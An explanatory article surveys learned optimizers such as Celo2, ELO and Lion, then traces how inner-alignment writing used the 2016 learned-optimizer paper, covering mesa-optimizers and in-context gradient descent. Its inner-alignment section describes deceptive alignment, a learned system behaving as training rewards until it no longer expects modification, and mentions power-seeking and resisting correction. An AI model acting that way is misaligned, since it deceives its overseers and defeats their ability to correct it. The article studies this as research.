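1. For every weight, Celo2 collects the gradient, the weight's current value, three running averages of past gradients, a running average of squared gradients and some statistics for the weight's row and column. It rescales each of these inputs across the tensor.
2. A network with two hidden layers of eight units turns the inputs into one number, the proposed change to that weight.
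3. If the tensor is a matrix, Celo2 orthogonalizes the proposed changes, as Muon does. Such a matrix usually changes the layer strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others, and orthogonalization makes the directions about equally strong.
4. Celo2 divides the result by its root mean square, which gives every tensor's update the same typical size.
5. It multiplies the update by the learning rate and subtracts it from the weights, along with any weight decay.

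With u for the proposed changes after step 3, the last two steps are

û(t) = u(t) / √(mean of u(t)²)

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(t) û(t) − η(t) λ θ(t)

where η(t) is the learning rate and λ the strength of the weight decay. Suppose that a tensor has just two weights and that u is (3, −4). The root mean square is 3.54, so û is (0.85, −1.13). If u were (0.003, −0.004), û would be exactly the same. The trained network therefore has no control over the overall size of a step, only over its direction.

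Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained this network on four image-classification tasks, with images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels and training runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. They estimated the meta-gradients with persistent evolution strategies. Meta-training took 4.5 hours on one GPU, compared with about 2.9 million chip-hours (4,000 TPU-months) for VeLO.

Two design choices lowered the loss substantially. A simpler version of Celo2, without orthogonalization, reached a validation loss of 3.81 on a language model with 30 million parameters. The loss rose to 3.96 when the researchers removed the division in step 4, and to 4.42 when they instead meta-trained without randomly rescaling the optimizee's parameters, a technique Lv and colleagues had used in 2017.

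The main tests were on much larger tasks than those in meta-training:

| Task | Tuning of the other optimizers | Result for Celo2 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models with 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters | AdamW: settings based on earlier, larger searches, plus three values of weight decay. VeLO: none | Lower loss than both |
| ImageNet classifier, 50,000 steps | AdamW: seven learning rates. VeLO: none | Better than AdamW; reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps |
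| Three Atari games | AdamW: learning rate tuned. VeLO: none | About level with AdamW, far better than VeLO |
| Language model with 124 million parameters | Muon: ten learning rates | Final loss of 3.368, against 3.356 for Muon |

Celo2 was tuned over seven learning rates and, on the language models, three values of weight decay. VeLO was run once because it is supposed to need no tuning, so the comparison is not quite even. Still, the largest language model was about a million times the size of the networks in Celo2's meta-training, and the ImageNet run was 25 times as long as the longest meta-training run. Unlike Celo2's, VeLO's meta-training had included ImageNet and the same type of classifier.

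The comparison with Muon gives the clearest evidence of how much learning helps. In a second version of Celo2, Moudgil and colleagues multiplied the orthogonalized updates by 0.2, as in their version of Muon. The final loss fell to 3.35588, compared with 3.35636 for Muon. The only remaining difference was that Muon orthogonalizes a running average of gradients, while Celo2 orthogonalizes the output of its trained network. Celo2 had the lower loss for most of the run, but the two were effectively tied by the end, when the trained network's advantage over a simple average was only 0.0005.

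People designed nearly everything else in Celo2. The inputs in step 1 are mostly the running averages that Adam and related optimizers use. The orthogonalization comes from Muon, and AdamW updates the embeddings and other parameters that are not suited to orthogonalization. The learning rate follows a standard schedule of a short warm-up and then a gradual decay, and the user tunes its peak. A version that applied the learned rule to every parameter, without orthogonalization, was stable on the 124-million-parameter language model but did worse.

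Celo2 improved on VeLO by putting hand-designed parts back, although Metz and colleagues had predicted in the VeLO paper that learned algorithms would replace the hand-designed parts of machine learning as computing power grew. Its success shows that a network can learn a good update direction on tiny tasks and apply it to models a million times larger, provided that people control the step size. Both VeLO and Celo had trouble learning when to take large or small steps on such models, and Celo2 does not show that a network can do this. Its success also suggests that VeLO's failure on large models was not simply due to a lack of meta-training.

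### Longer runs in 2026

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues improved Celo2 by changing only how they meta-trained it. Their method, called ELO, saves the optimizee's state at the lowest-loss point of each run. It then starts 80 percent of new runs from a saved state, so meta-training spends more time on the later stages where learned optimizers tend to fail. In a test that raised this share to 90 percent, chains of restarts reached step 91,221, although each run covered at most 2,000 steps.

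Starting so many runs late made meta-training unstable, because an untrained optimizer quickly ruined them. The researchers therefore first trained the optimizer to imitate a hand-designed "expert" optimizer, using a meta-objective that measured how closely its updates matched the expert's in direction and size. During meta-training, the weight on imitation fell steadily to zero while the weight on the optimizee's own loss rose. Muon was the best expert for Celo2.

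The resulting optimizer, ELO-Celo2, had a lower validation loss than both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, it beat AdamW and the original Celo2, but Muon had the lowest loss. The learning rate for each optimizer was chosen from seven values. On ImageNet, a vision transformer reached 76.4 percent accuracy with ELO-Celo2, 75.9 percent with Celo2 and 74.0 percent with AdamW; Muon was not included in the comparison. Huang and colleagues concluded that their optimizers still transfer less well across model sizes than the best hand-designed ones. They had meta-trained on only four tiny tasks and consider larger-scale meta-training crucial for better generalization.

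A second approach limits what the learned optimizer can do. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, published in October, divided an optimizee's weights into groups of up to 256. For each group, their optimizer stores averages of past gradients over separate periods, which become longer further back in time: the latest gradient, then the two before it, then the four before those, and so on. A network with about 37,000 parameters assigns each average a coefficient, and the update is

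Δθ = −(α(1) S(1) + α(2) S(2) + … + α(H) S(H))

where S(h) is the average for period h and α(h) its coefficient. The coefficients are never negative, so the update always follows some weighted average of past gradients. This restriction probably helps to keep the optimizer stable far outside its meta-training conditions.

Meta-training took less than one GPU-hour and used four networks with under 10,000 parameters each, in runs of 160 steps. The optimizer trained BERT-Tiny, a small language model, for 100,000 steps and reached a validation loss of 3.46, against 3.81 for Adam. On GPT-Tiny, another small model, the losses after 50,000 steps were much closer, at 4.25 against 4.27 for Adam. In both of the learned optimizer's runs, Adam still trained the embeddings and the output layer.

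This is a striking increase in run length, but the comparison was easy. Adam used its default settings, Muon was not included, and both language models had only a few million parameters. The gain on BERT-Tiny depended on a very long memory. When Choi and colleagues limited the history to 63 steps, the loss rose to 3.82, slightly worse than Adam's. The full history used 301 megabytes, compared with 35 for Adam, and on GPT-Tiny each step took more than twice as long.

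### Searching for formulas, and use in practice

Another way to automate optimizer design is to search for a short formula or program. As Metz and colleagues recount, Bello and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning in 2017, and Zheng and colleagues (2022) first meta-trained a neural network and then condensed it into a formula. The best-known result is Lion, which Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google found in 2023 by evolving programs and then simplifying the best one by hand. Lion takes a weighted average of the current gradient and a running average of earlier ones, keeps only the sign for each weight, and moves every weight by the same amount. It stores one running average per weight, while Adam stores two. People can read, check and adjust such a rule as easily as a hand-designed one. Google also reported using Lion in a production system that predicts clicks on search ads.

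No large AI developer appears to have reported using a neural-network optimizer to train its main models. Huang and colleagues still described hand-designed optimizers as the dominant choice in July 2026. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, adapted Muon when it looked for an alternative to AdamW. Learned optimizers currently give such developers little reason to switch. Celo2 still needs a tuned learning rate, and each step takes about 1.3 times as long as with Adam. It also stores about five numbers per weight, including the weight itself, compared with three for Adam. The largest published comparison with Muon went up to only 1.3 billion parameters, and Muon performed better.

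## How writing on inner alignment used the paper, 2019 to 2026

AI developers have found little use for learned optimizers, but the 2016 paper interested AI safety researchers, who wanted to know whether training could produce an optimizer that nobody had asked for, and what it would aim at. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied most of the vocabulary for this question. It cites the 2016 paper twice, once as evidence that networks can learn to optimize and once as an example of what it does not cover.

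### The definitions and the two citations

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The definition concerns the algorithm a system runs, so you cannot tell from behaviour alone whether something is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for those with a low loss, but the image classifier it produces usually is not.

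Their other terms build on this one:

- A base optimizer searches through algorithms according to a base objective. In machine learning it is usually gradient descent, and the base objective is the loss or reward.
- A mesa-optimizer is a learned algorithm that is itself an optimizer. It chooses between outputs according to its mesa-objective, which the programmers do not specify.
- A meta-optimizer is a system whose task is to produce a base optimizer.
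- Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers want.

The simplest example of an inner alignment failure in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If the agent has learned to seek red things instead, it will navigate skilfully to the wrong place in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. The paper's greatest concern is deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer works out what its training rewards and behaves accordingly until it no longer expects anyone to modify it. The paper describes its analysis as speculative and states that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

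Hubinger and colleagues first cited the 2016 paper in a footnote to the claim that a neural network could itself run an optimization algorithm. They mentioned two agents that plan inside the network: TreeQN, which searches a tree of possible future states, and Universal Planning Networks, which improve a plan by gradient descent. People had built the optimization into both agents. The footnote then cited the 2016 paper and RL², a reinforcement learning method, as showing that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. Hubinger and colleagues inferred that training a sufficiently expressive network could produce something like a Universal Planning Network from scratch, including its internal optimization steps.

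They cited the 2016 paper a second time when discussing meta-optimization, as an example of a meta-learning system that people might design to help tune gradient descent. They wrote that the result could be called a learned optimizer, but that it was "not the form of learned optimization that we are interested in". The task in meta-optimization is optimization itself, whereas in mesa-optimization the task can be anything, and the network ends up optimizing because that helps with the task.

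These citations are compatible, since the 2016 paper can show what a recurrent network can learn without being an example of the danger. It is less clear how much the paper shows, because Andrychowicz and colleagues trained their LSTM to optimize and gave it the gradients as input.

### The labels applied to the 2016 setup

In the 2016 experiment on MNIST digits, Adam trained the LSTM, and the LSTM trained a small classifier. Which of the new terms fits each of these three layers depends on what one treats as the product. Hubinger and colleagues did not assign the labels below, which are inferred from the definitions.

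| Part of the setup | If the product is the MNIST network | If the product is the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | Meta-optimizer | Base optimizer |
| LSTM | Base optimizer | Learned algorithm, possibly a mesa-optimizer |
| MNIST network | Learned algorithm | Part of the LSTM's task |

The computation is the same in both columns. Hubinger and colleagues accept such double labels elsewhere in their paper, noting that in a future where AI services develop other AI services, one service could be both a meta-optimizer of the service below it and a mesa-optimizer with respect to the service above. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger explained that meta-optimization happens one level above where people expect optimization, and mesa-optimization one level below.

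Hubinger and colleagues' stated criterion for excluding the 2016 paper is the network's task. The LSTM's task is to optimize another network, while an RL² agent's task is to collect rewards, and it learns only because learning helps it do so. The designers' intentions don't explain the exclusion, because the designers of RL² also intended their network to learn, and Hubinger and colleagues still placed it among the closest existing things to a mesa-optimizer.

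The source of the objective seems to matter more for safety than either. In the 2016 paper, people wrote both the meta-objective and the optimizee's loss, whereas the worry about mesa-optimizers is that training will settle on an objective nobody wrote. This difference is structural, so it doesn't depend on what the designers intended.

The LSTM is also probably not an optimizer by their definition. It never evaluates the loss or compares candidate updates, and it receives information about the objective only through a gradient computed elsewhere. Adam's update formula wouldn't meet the definition either, yet Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers. The definition therefore fits only the whole loop of update rule, optimizee, loss and backpropagation. In the 2016 loop, training produced the update rule and people wrote the rest. Maheswaranathan and colleagues later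 found momentum, clipping and learning-rate schedules inside similar networks. These mechanisms are ways of using a gradient rather than forms of search.

The 2016 paper therefore only partly supports the footnote, because an agent that learned all its own planning would also have to learn an objective and a way to work out how to do better on it.

### Does learning inside a network require search?

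RL² comes closer, because its network has to learn about each new problem while acting in it. Duan and colleagues trained a recurrent network on many reinforcement learning problems. The network receives its past actions and rewards along with each observation, and it keeps its internal state from one episode to the next. After training, its weights stay fixed, but it still improves at a new problem as it gains experience. Wang and colleagues reported similar adaptation in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*. Hubinger and colleagues judged that, of the research existing in 2019, this work came closest to producing mesa-optimizers.

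They also had a theoretical reason to expect optimization inside networks trained on varied problems. Suppose that training has P units of "optimization power" to spend on N kinds of environment, each of which needs a different policy. Building a learned algorithm that can do x units of its own optimization uses up f(x) of the total. The optimization applied to each environment is then

(P − f(x)) / N + x

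Training must divide its remaining optimization power among all N environments, while the learned algorithm can apply all of its own to the one it is in. If training must use ten units of optimization power to give the learned algorithm one, internal optimization is worthwhile once N exceeds 10. Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model that makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions".

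In 2020, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, presented results of this kind as learning algorithms that had emerged spontaneously. It became one of the site's most upvoted posts and started a long argument, in which critics said the results followed from basic reinforcement learning theory. Many of the test problems were bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts. The best policy is to try the options and then stay with the one that has the highest payout, so a well-trained agent will do that. An agent playing Pong similarly adjusts its moves to the ball's position. The critics saw almost no evidence of search in such behavior, because a network that had only learned good rules for reacting would behave the same way.

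Defenders of the post pointed out that the researchers who built these networks had described them as running their own reinforcement learning algorithms. In one experiment, researchers had tested whether their network planned ahead or learned by simple trial and error, and concluded that it planned. The defenders also found it hard to see how an RL² agent could quickly find its way through unfamiliar mazes without searching. Other participants thought the focus on search was too narrow, because a network that learns while in use could gain abilities its developers did not expect, whatever algorithm it runs.

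The critics had the stronger argument about evidence, because the definition depends on internal structure and the experiments mostly measured behaviour. Hubinger similarly said on AXRP that RL² seemed closest to the idea, but that researchers could not look inside such models well enough to know whether they were searching. This criticism does not apply to the point about unexpected abilities, because that point does not depend on search.

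### Gradient descent inside transformers

Later work tried to identify the algorithm. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, can learn a task from examples in their input without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed that some transformers do this by gradient descent. They trained small transformers on linear regression. Each input contained pairs of numbers, x and y, from a new linear function, followed by another x for which the network had to predict y.

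An ordinary program could solve this by fitting a weight w, starting from zero. With the loss ½ Σ (w x(i) − y(i))² and a learning rate η, one step of gradient descent gives w = η Σ y(i) x(i). The prediction is then

w x(q) = η Σ y(i) · [x(i) x(q)]

A simplified attention layer can compute the same sum. Attention, the main operation in a transformer, compares a query with each item in the input and adds up the items' values, weighted by how well each item matches the query. Here y(i) is the value and x(i) x(q) is the match. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query of 3 and η = 0.1, one step of gradient descent moves w to 1 and predicts 3. The attention layer computes 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 3. More steps would bring the prediction closer to the right answer, 6, and additional layers can perform them.

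Training did find this solution in one-layer networks with simplified attention. These networks made the same predictions as one step of gradient descent and responded in the same way to small changes in the input. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs.

Because those networks were trained specifically to solve regression problems, the researchers later described their in-context learning as "forced". Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, instead trained transformers to predict the next item in synthetic sequences, most simply ones in which a fixed matrix turns each item into the next. They reported that the early layers join each item to the one before it, which creates pairs of inputs and targets. Later layers use the pairs to fit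 an internal linear model Φ by reducing

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s(k+1) − Φ s(k)‖²

where s(k) is the k-th item and the sum runs over the sequence so far. Von Oswald and colleagues called this mechanism a mesa-optimizer, in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. It goes further than the 2016 LSTM in two respects: the network works out the gradient step itself from raw data, and its training task was prediction rather than optimization.

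Reactions to the 2022 paper were divided. The forum summary *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* quotes the commenter davidad, who considered it strong evidence "that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Another commenter, nostalgebraist, thought the label was empty. The network computes a formula that equals the gradient step for squared error, but it contains nothing that could take the gradient of a different loss. nostalgebraist argued that if an optimizer need not be able to change objectives, any program can be called one, because it is always possible to choose a function that the program's behavior maximizes. This is a serious problem for the claim that the networks meet the 2019 definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective.

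In *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, Blaine objected that the clean result holds only for simplified attention and linear regression. With the softmax function that ordinary transformers use, the match to gradient descent was close but inexact. Blaine also argued that language models don't use examples the way regression does. A model shown several countries and their capitals has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and it uses the examples mainly to identify which kind of question to answer. The 2023 experiments partly address these objections because they included ordinary softmax transformers trained on next-item prediction, but their sequences were still synthetic.

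Others accepted the label but doubted that it mattered for safety. They argued that the internal loss measures how well a small model fits the numbers in the input, not the real-world consequences of an output, so it gives the network no reason to seek power or resist correction. Defenders of the label replied that ordinary gradient descent does not score such consequences either, and people still call it an optimizer. They conceded that the result leaves open whether a network would learn an objective about the outside world. The result does weaken the argument that internal optimization is too inefficient or unnatural for training to find.

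### The "Hot Mess" experiment

A 2026 experiment approached the problem from the other direction, by training transformers to imitate an optimizer and measuring how they failed. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the errors of advanced AI will look like steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like inconsistent behaviour. One of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, had earlier helped to develop persistent evolution strategies for training learned optimizers. They divided error into two parts:

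error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result lies from the target, and variance is how widely results scatter around their average. They used the term "error-incoherence" for the share of the error that comes from variance.

The experiment used a quadratic function with a condition number of 50, meaning its steepest direction curves 50 times as sharply as its shallowest. A hand-coded program ran steepest descent on this function from many random starting points, with steps of fixed length. Transformers of various sizes then learned to predict each step from the current position, with the numbers written out as digits. In testing, each transformer had to follow its own predictions from step to step, so its mistakes could accumulate.

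Error-incoherence rose during a run for every model. Smaller models eventually strayed from the path and stalled, which limited their variance. Larger models came closer to the minimum, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to carry out long, coherent sequences of actions. In a blog post, they took their overall results as evidence that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained the AI to have.

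RobertM (2026) made the strongest objection in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, arguing that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a tendency to pursue something else. The small transformers missed the minimum because they were poor at the task, and nothing suggests that they were optimizing for something else. RobertM concluded that the experiment offers almost no evidence about misaligned superintelligence. The measure can also mislead, because a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost entirely "incoherent" even though it hardly ever errs. In reply, a member of the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment.

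The objection seems right, especially because every training example came from a program descending the same kind of function toward its minimum, so the transformers had little opportunity to learn a different objective. The experiment does show that a network can imitate individual optimization steps well and still be unreliable when it has to chain them together.

### Three ways for a learned optimizer to fail

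Hägele and colleagues also split bias into two parts, one from a model's departure from its training objective and one from the choice of the wrong training objective. The first part can itself have two causes, as Hubinger's favourite example on AXRP illustrates. An agent trains on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, and then faces larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. If it gets lost, it has lost a capability, but if it walks efficiently to the arrow, it has kept the capability and is using it for the wrong objective.

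Learned optimizers have often failed in the way the lost agent does. In three such cases, the only result was a badly trained optimizee: the 2016 LSTM stopped working when the activation function changed, its rebuilt version made the loss rise again on long runs, and VeLO became unstable on a very large language model.

Learned optimizers have also done poorly because of badly chosen meta-objectives. Optimizers scored over short runs make early gains at the expense of later progress, and the 2019 optimizer that was scored on training loss did poorly on test images. Such an optimizer does what its designers rewarded, so the mistake is in their choice of objective. In the terms of Hubinger and colleagues, this is a failure of outer alignment.

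No published experiment appears to show a learned optimizer doing the equivalent of walking to the arrow, which would mean skilfully driving down some quantity other than the loss it was supposed to reduce on an unfamiliar network. The nearest candidate is the 2020 optimizer of Metz and colleagues, which kept shrinking the weights after the loss had reached zero. But shrinking them did not raise the loss in that test, and it may well have helped with the validation loss on which the researchers had trained the optimizer. This would count as an inner alignment failure only if the optimizer kept competently shrinking the weights where doing so made the loss worse.
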